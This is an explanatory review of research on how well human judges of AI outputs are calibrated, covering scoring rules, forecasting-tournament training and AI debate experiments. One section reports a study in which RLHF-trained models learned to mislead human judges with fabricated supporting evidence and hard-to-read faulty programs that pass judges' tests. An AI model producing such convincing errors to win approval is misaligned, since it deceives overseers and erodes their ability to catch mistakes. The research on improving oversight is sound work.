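# Improving the calibration of human overseers of AI: evidence from forecasting tournaments and from debate experiments

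## What does it mean for a judge of AI outputs to be well calibrated?

AI developers rely on people, called overseers or judges, to check what their systems produce. A judge reads an output, such as an answer to a question or a plan that a software agent proposes to carry out, decides whether it is correct or acceptable, and may also say how confident they are. A judge is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that prove right. For example, a well-calibrated judge who gives 100 verdicts at 80% confidence gets about 80 of them right. Two bodies of research bear on how to improve calibration. One comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In the other, which is newer, researchers test whether people judge AI outputs better after hearing two AI systems argue against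 each other.

Oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the steps. People rank several outputs of the model, and the developer combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output, and finally adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. A mistaken human judgement can therefore affect many later outputs.

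None of these steps uses the judge's confidence, though they easily could. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a training objective in which each example i has its own weight, L = Σ wᵢ · ℓ(r(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how badly the reward model r fits the human label yᵢ. These weights come from the consistency of the annotators and of the items. They could also come from the judge's stated confidence, provided that verdicts given with 90% confidence are more reliable than those given with 60%.

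Confidence can also decide which cases go to a second reviewer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such a rule on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater checked every sentence for factual accuracy, and its rating stood if its confidence exceeded 0.62. People rated the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote 71.3%. Combining the two gave 89.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose 0.62 because combined accuracy on these same sentences was near its peak there, so the result probably overstates the gain slightly.

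That experiment used a machine's confidence, but the arrangement is the same when the first judge is a person. If that person is overconfident, bad verdicts clear the threshold and nobody reviews them. Shi and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they kept whichever answer, the human's or the model's, had the higher confidence. Raters who had worked through subtasks prepared by a model reported more confidence than unassisted raters, so the rule chose their answers more often. The combined accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Escalation also cannot repair errors that both judges share, according to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that accept confident verdicts and pass the rest to another judge.

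### Calibration, resolution and selective accuracy

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts on AI answers. The judge states 90% confidence in 50 of them, and 40 of those prove right. The judge states 60% confidence in the other 50, and 30 of those prove right. The judge is well calibrated at 60%, because 60% of those verdicts are right, but overconfident at 90%, because only 80% are. If 48 of the 50 verdicts given at 90% had been right, the judge would have been underconfident at that level. Anyone who relies on the stated 90% will expect five errors in that group, when there are actually ten.

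A calibration curve shows the same comparison as a graph. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence and plot the share of right verdicts in each bin against that confidence. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The judge in the example has one point on the diagonal and one ten percentage points below it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the curve with a single number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and share right, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin, and it is 0.05 for the judge in the example.

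Such curves need a lot of data. A judge whose true accuracy is 90% would get 40 or fewer out of 50 verdicts right only about 2% of the time, so the example is fair evidence of overconfidence. Eight right out of ten would be almost no evidence, because the same judge would do that badly about a quarter of the time.

Good calibration is also not enough. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a weather forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain. That forecaster is calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella today. An overseer could do the same by stating 70% confidence in each of 100 verdicts when 70 of them are right. Both lack resolution, the ability to give different confidence to cases that turn out differently.

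Resolution makes it worthwhile to set doubtful verdicts aside. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain after those below some confidence threshold are removed, and coverage is the share that remains; *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives the formal definitions for a medical system that defers uncertain cases to a reviewer. With a threshold of 90%, the judge in the example has a selective accuracy of 80% at a coverage of 50%. The two figures should be reported together, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) insists, because a judge could reach 100% selective accuracy by keeping a single safe verdict. The same work recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*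 (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged transcripts of AI debates. Dropping verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy on them.

At a fixed coverage, selective accuracy depends only on how confidence ranks the verdicts. If the judge in the example had said 99% and 51% instead of 90% and 60%, the same 50 verdicts would be kept and the same 40 would be right, although calibration would be far worse. Conversely, relabelling the original judge's 90% verdicts as 80% would make the judge perfectly calibrated without exposing any more errors. When Shi and colleagues rescaled their own confidence scores, calibration error fell on the pooled data, but the rescaling did not necessarily help to separate right answers from wrong ones. A manager who wants a second look at the least certain half of all cases therefore needs judges with resolution, but accepting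 only verdicts that are at least 90% likely to be right also requires calibration, because the stated probabilities must be accurate.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the example, a verdict given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while one given at 60% scores 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5, which over 100 verdicts gives 0.205. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25 however many verdicts are right, because each one contributes 0.5².

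A judge does best under this score by stating the probability they believe. If a judge believes that a verdict has probability p of being right but states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The score also splits into three parts. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, write it as

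Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability
= (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

where N is the number of judgments, nₖ the number made at confidence fₖ, ōₖ the share of those that came true, and ō the share that came true overall. The calibration term is an error, so a smaller value means better calibration, whereas a larger resolution term is better. In the example ō is 0.7. Calibration is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.005. Resolution is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.010, and variability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Putting these together gives 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205, as before.

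The table compares this judge with four others, each giving 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Calibration | Resolution | Variability | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 90% on 50 (40 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| Always 50%, 70 right | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Always 70%, 70 right | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
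| Always 90%, 80 right | 0.010 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.170 |

The judges in the last two rows have the same Brier score but differ in calibration and accuracy. One is perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer could catch 25 of that judge's 30 errors by rechecking only the verdicts at 50%. The other makes fewer errors but is overconfident, and gives a reviewer no indication of which verdicts to recheck. A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. The judge who always says 90% has a lower score than the judge in the first row but is worse calibrated. This matters for reading the debate experiments, because Khan and colleagues and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) both take a lower score as a sign of better calibration.

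The variability term is part of the problem. In a forecasting tournament, it depends on how often the events happen, which no forecaster controls. But when a judge estimates the probability that their own verdict is right, the base rate ō is the judge's accuracy, so a judge who gets more answers right will usually lower their Brier score without getting better at judging how confident to be.

Tournament papers use a scale twice as long, from 0 to 2. They follow Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula, which adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so a two-outcome question counts the error once for "yes" and again for "no". Mellers and colleagues give the case of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. On this scale, the judge in the example scores 0.41 and the judge who always says 50% scores 0.50. Halving a tournament score converts it to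 the shorter scale, but only for questions with two outcomes, as most of the tournament's questions had.

### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The tournament evidence comes from a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page, the programme aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate and timely through better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that IARPA supported five university teams through four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* credits its success to training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction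 markets, grouping its best forecasters into elite teams, and formulas for combining forecasts.

The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers, and Mellers and colleagues report those from the first two years. Forecasters gave probabilities for 199 questions, 85 in the first year and 114 in the second, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their forecasts as often as they liked. All the forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men.

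In the first year the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three training conditions and one of four ways of working. Some people got no training, and the others took a module of about 45 minutes on either imagining scenarios or reasoning with probabilities. People worked alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, in teams of up to 25 who talked on a website, or as traders in a prediction market. Excluding the traders, 1,593 people started in nine conditions, about 177 in each. In the second year the researchers kept the probability training and an untrained group, limited teams to 15 people, and put the 60 best performers from the first year into five elite teams of 12.

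The randomisation has some weaknesses. In the second year, returning forecasters stayed in their condition if it still existed, and the untrained group included some people who had received scenario training earlier, which would tend to hide an effect of training. Team members also got extra instruction in how to work as a group, so comparing teams with lone forecasters tests that instruction as well as the discussion. The elite teams were picked for their record rather than at random.

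Each forecaster's task was to minimise their average Brier score across days and questions. Because forecasters chose which questions to answer, the researchers standardised scores within each question before comparing groups, so that choosing easy questions would not look like skill. Payment did not depend on accuracy. Anyone who met the minimum of 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, with another $100 for returning. Accurate forecasters gained status through leader boards that showed the scores of the top 10% in each condition. Mellers and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selection each improved both calibration and resolution. In 2017 IARPA made the project's data public, including millions of forecasts.

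### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who usually knows less than they do picks an answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. They hypothesized that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer the experimenter assigns it, and the judge questions the AI before deciding. Experimenters usually assign the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues introduced the procedure as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert must judge an expert who may be hiding the truth.

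*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, which makes consultancy a natural baseline. It is a harsh one, though, because a model in ordinary use may well argue for the right answer more than half of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder version that does not force the consultant to defend a false answer, so its comparisons are not interchangeable with the earlier ones. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities partly because some arguments will be too complex for a judge to follow in either debate or consultancy. They hoped that a judge in that position would at least report being unsure rather than become confident in the wrong answer.

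## How well calibrated are people who judge AI outputs today?

People who judge AI answers without any special procedure are usually overconfident, and their confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this most directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answer and usually its explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

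The researchers also recorded the internal probability, not normally shown to users, that each model assigned to its own answer. They compared the two sets of probabilities on expected calibration error and area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, so it measures something close to resolution.

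| Model | Calibration error: model itself | People, default explanation | People, matched wording | AUC: model itself | People, default explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people who read the default explanations had about twice the models' calibration error, mostly because they were overconfident. On the trivia questions, their error was close to the models'. People's AUC was about 0.6 in all three cases, and asking everyone to be a little less sure would not have raised it.

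The choice of questions may account for part of the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions so that the model's internal confidence would be spread evenly, which usually made the set harder. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those used in the experiment, so a person who expected its usual accuracy would have been 22 percentage points too confident. Question choice cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, which had the highest calibration error among people judging it, because its accuracy was 51% on the full set of multiple-choice questions and 50% on the selected ones.

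In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. People were most confident after reading long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (AUC 0.57).

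People were sensibly less confident when the model said it was unsure. Steyvers and colleagues used this to simulate a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Calibration error fell and AUC rose for all three models (see table). They tuned the confidence cut-offs for each wording on the same data, which biases the results in the method's favor. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, both still better than with default explanations. Some of the miscalibration therefore comes from what judges are shown. If judges know too little about a subject to check the answer themselves, training will not recover information that the explanation leaves out.

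Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A manager could still have used better confidence judgments to decide which answers to send to an expert.

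### Estimating one's own performance with AI

A person who uses AI to reach a verdict also has to judge whether that verdict is right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with the help of GPT-4o. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. After each problem they also rated their confidence on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". Their ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC was 0.62, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found.

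The participants overestimated the AI as well. They thought GPT-4o alone would solve 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Most said they relied on it heavily, and according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, they rarely sent it more than one prompt per problem.

Using AI may not have made people worse at judging themselves. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and gave only some of them the AI. People with AI got 13.3 problems right on average and estimated 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6, so both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four problems. The first study had pointed to a larger bias with AI, but its comparison group was an earlier sample of 3,543 people who were offered no such bonus.

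People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, and the two other parts of the literacy questionnaire were not reliably linked to overestimation. The data therefore support a weaker claim than that of Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, who told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

People sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their own scores on a six-question test. All five groups predicted too low on average, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the other four. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

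Whether people are overconfident also depends on how good the model is. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 missed one of 77 questions on an official test. Someone who still expects such a model to get only 17 or 18 of 20 questions right is underconfident. The overconfidence measured with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o should therefore not be applied unchanged to newer models. Overconfidence matters most on tasks where models still make many mistakes that users cannot see.

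### The confirmation bias studies

In consultancy, judges who always agree with the AI do no better than guessing. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested judges under more realistic conditions. These judges knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which made it tempting to defer.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

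The judges did not simply defer to the model, however. On the log-odds scale, where equal steps represent equal amounts of evidence, they moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. In 72 cases they ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from what it said, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Judges who rely on catching contradictions will do worse when a model is wrong but consistent.

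Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation. The arguments did not reliably improve overall accuracy (73% with them, 69% without). They did help on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Brier scores were worse with the arguments (0.376 against 0.329). These scores are almost certainly on the scale from 0 to 2, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a person who was certain of every answer and right 71% of the time would score only 0.29. A person who always gave the model's answer a probability of 75% would score 0.375. People who read the arguments therefore did about as well as this simple rule, and people who only talked to the model did better.

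Recchia and colleagues interpret this as a difference in calibration, which they attribute to the second group's greater confidence in a model that was usually right. But the Brier score also reflects accuracy and resolution, and their other planned calibration measures showed no difference.

Judges in the second study had more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it. Experts thought only about 40% of the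 listed questions were likely to help.

After the online research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to the last 39 people, did not prevent this. Becoming more confident in a wrong answer can be reasonable in a single case, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. It should not happen on average. If e stands for whatever the research turns up, the expected change in the log-odds of an answer that is in fact wrong is

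Σ P(e | wrong) · log [P(e | right) / P(e | wrong)]

summed over all possible e. This quantity is never positive for someone who knows how likely each piece of evidence is in either case. Participants must therefore have given too much weight to what they found, unless they were unlucky with the dozen or so questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Another possibility is that online sources misled people on the same questions that had misled GPT-4. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a large group who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer, but the study had only ten such people. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but the best two scored higher than all 106 participants who saw the AI's answers.

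The same work also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may have come from people relying on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and deferring to the model when they did not. That advantage will shrink as models become able to answer every question their judges can.

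### Training that makes errors harder to spot

Judges also face outputs from models trained to win human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared two small models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test.

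Training the models raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for question answering with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they were not trying less hard. The trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests the judges wrote. When the researchers trained the models on correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

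Judges in the study by Wen and colleagues reported their confidence in steps of 25 percentage points. After the model was trained with RLHF, they were more often 100% confident that wrong answers to reading questions were right. But the payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn that the ratings are not true probabilities, so the study shows a loss of accuracy but only suggests a loss of calibration. The results also mean that a judge who is well calibrated on one model's outputs may not stay so once training has made the errors more convincing.

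*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs even when these encourage overreliance, so their ratings are a poor guide to how well they oversee a system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks without clear criteria, so systematic errors could go unnoticed until after a dangerous system is in use. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to testing calibration. In it, 80 people judged GPT-5's answers to LSAT questions. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the AI's probabilities. The study measured how often people followed right and wrong answers and how accurate they were, which is not calibration in the sense used here.

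The studies differ in how much they can show about calibration.

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 | Stated probabilities against the model's accuracy | Yes |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 246 and 452 | Estimated against actual score | Only for the total score |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | 704 | Predicted against actual score | Only for the total score |
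| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 | Accuracy, log-odds, Brier score | Mixed with accuracy |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 | Accuracy, log-odds | No |
| Wen and colleagues | 45 | Accuracy, rough confidence ratings | No |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 80 | Accuracy, agreement with the AI | No |

### Systematic human error as a research problem

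The UK government's AI Security Institute treats these failures as a problem for cognitive science. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, covers how developers can train a model to produce good outputs when its human judges have limited attention, biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. It focuses on systematic errors because random ones tend to cancel out over many ratings, while a model can learn to exploit an error that most raters share.

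The agenda assumes that the model has more knowledge than its raters and any AI assistants helping them, and that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. A rater's confidence can be scored only if that last assumption holds.

The Alignment Project's *Cognitive science* invites researchers to apply for money from an international fund of over £15 million to work on the questions it poses. Several of these match methods tested in forecasting tournaments. They include whether training improves if developers give less weight to a rater's unsure judgments or to poorly calibrated raters, and whether it helps to pool several raters' judgments or to let the raters talk first. The agenda also asks whether more time to reflect is worth the smaller number of ratings, and whether raters who can question the model learn when to believe it. The results of Recchia and colleagues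 bear on the last two questions and are not encouraging.

UK AISI raises the separate difficulty that nearly everything an auditor of AI agents sees is harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure. If 1% of actions are harmful, an auditor who approves every action with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the harmful ones.

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that developers depend on human judgments at every stage, from choosing training data to supervising finished systems, yet have hardly examined how people make them. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's own expertise. Calibration has no clear meaning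 where people disagree about values, because no outcome settles who was right. The experiments in this section mostly concern the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. Shi and colleagues (2026), who describe the human judge as "fast becoming the weak link", add that time pressure makes this problem worse.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is a workshop proposal about what human feedback measures. Psychologists have long known that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, that people's estimates shift towards a number they saw beforehand, and that people often stop searching at the first acceptable answer. According to the proposal, researchers have rarely applied this work to people rating open-ended text.

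## Does training in probability improve calibration?

Less than an hour of training made the Good Judgment Project's forecasters more accurate for months. The training's effect on calibration was small, and most of the measured gain was in resolution. Courses that directly target confidence can reduce overconfidence, but some do so by making people less sure of everything, including judgments they should have been more confident in.

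### The tournament's two training modules

The project's probability module took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. For example, to estimate the chance that a prime minister will leave office this year, a forecaster would first look up how often prime ministers leave office in a given year. The module also taught forecasters to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to extrapolate continuously changing quantities from their past values. It warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common an outcome is in general).

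The scenario module was equally long but less numerical. Forecasters practised imagining more possible futures and laying them out in decision trees. They also learned not to predict too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities totalling more than 100%.

Mellers and colleagues found that both modules improved Brier scores in the first year and that the probability module improved them more (p = .026 for the difference). Trained forecasters beat untrained ones again in the second year (p < .001). The table gives the scores of people who forecast alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

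| Year and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, none | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

These scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probability module improved them by 0.01 to 0.02. People who already worked in teams gained less from the module in the second year, when untrained forecasters working alone did much worse than everyone else.

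Mellers and colleagues also tested calibration and resolution separately. Training improved calibration in the first year (p = .04). For the second year they report p < .05, but their test statistic, F(1, 938) = 3.78, corresponds to a p-value of about .052. The effect on resolution was much clearer (p < .001 in both years). Based on the test statistics, training accounts for about 0.4% of the variation between forecasters in calibration in each year and about 2% of the variation in resolution.

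Training had a weak effect on calibration partly because the forecasters were well calibrated overall. They were slightly overconfident, and the untrained ones more so. The worst errors came from forecasts of 100%. Those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update early forecasts, which a warning about overconfidence may not fix.

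The method of measurement may also exaggerate the contrast. The average forecaster answered 48 questions in the first year, and the researchers sorted each person's forecasts into narrow bins. When a bin holds only a few forecasts, the share that came true depends partly on luck. This inflates the measured calibration error and resolution by about the same amount, and the effect is larger for people who answer fewer questions. Trained forecasters answered fewer questions in the first year, so the method could overstate their gain in resolution and understate their gain in calibration. The two distortions cancel in the Brier score, so the overall improvement is more certain than how much of it came from calibration and how much from resolution.

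### Four years of CHAMPS KNOW

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years of the tournament. They compared trained and untrained people who forecast alone and attempted more than 30 questions in a year. The project revised the course every year but always kept it under an hour. By the third year it consisted of ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six deal with reasoning about probability and include comparison classes, also called reference classes (C), mathematical and statistical models (M), post-mortems of earlier forecasts (P), and selecting the questions that most deserve effort (S). The last four deal with politics: the key players, norms and institutions, other perspectives, and unexpected events.

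| Year | Course | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability module | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario module | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW, revised | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, but the second year's figure was 12%. The published average scores for the fourth year show the untrained group ahead, although the text describes a gain from training. Presumably someone swapped the two numbers.

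Training helped every year, but it helped less in the last two, when the course was most elaborate. The experiment cannot show why, because the project changed the content, the questions and the pool of volunteers at the same time. The comparison also became less like a randomised trial over the years. New recruits joined, but returning forecasters stayed in their earlier condition, and the analysis counted only people who forecast often enough. If training affected who returned or how much they forecast, the groups would differ in more than their training.

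In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast. They ticked at least one box for 69% of their 6,714 explanations. Forecasts explained by comparison classes, models or choosing how much effort to devote to a question were more accurate than those with no box ticked. When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes were associated with better scores. Post-mortems and considering other perspectives were associated with worse scores, in the case of post-mortems probably because people conduct them after a bad forecast. As a group, the probability principles were associated with greater accuracy, but the political ones were not.

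These are correlations based on forecasters' reports of their own reasoning. Each forecast was scored relative to others on the same question, so the correlations can't be explained by comparison classes being easier to find for easy questions. But better forecasters may have been more inclined to use comparison classes, or to report using them. A firmer test would randomly assign people to learn one principle and not the others. The project's researchers never did this because they wanted to win the tournament.

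Practice explains only part of the benefit of training. Chang and colleagues measured practice by the number of forecasts a person made per question. In the first year, the benefit that came through practice was about 0.02 standardised points, out of a total difference of roughly 0.12. The third year's estimate was also about 0.02, on the edge of statistical significance, and the second and fourth years showed no reliable effect. Chang and colleagues count three supporting years in their discussion, but their results support two at most. Practice also cannot easily explain the first year's pattern over time, since trained forecasters were already ahead at the start. Taking part in an earlier year of the tournament made no significant difference.

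This is also an imperfect measure of practice. Someone who forecasts a question five times has usually seen more news than someone who forecasts it once, and can do better on that question without gaining any skill.

### Training by feedback

Older research tried to improve calibration by giving people feedback on their performance. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. People learned a good deal, but almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

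Later results are mixed. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the training app modestly improved calibration and accuracy. This result comes from comparing statistically matched students, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

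*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested two kinds of feedback, and neither improved calibration. In the more detailed kind, participants received a score after every judgment and learned at the end of each block whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated throughout, but they did not improve more than others.

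Two studies used professional intelligence analysts. In one of them, *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts brief instruction in how to set out and combine the information in a probability problem. Their answers became more coherent, meaning closer to obeying the rules of probability. But coherent answers can still be badly calibrated. For example, an analyst who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day is coherent, because the two add up to 100%, but is badly calibrated if it rains on half of the days.

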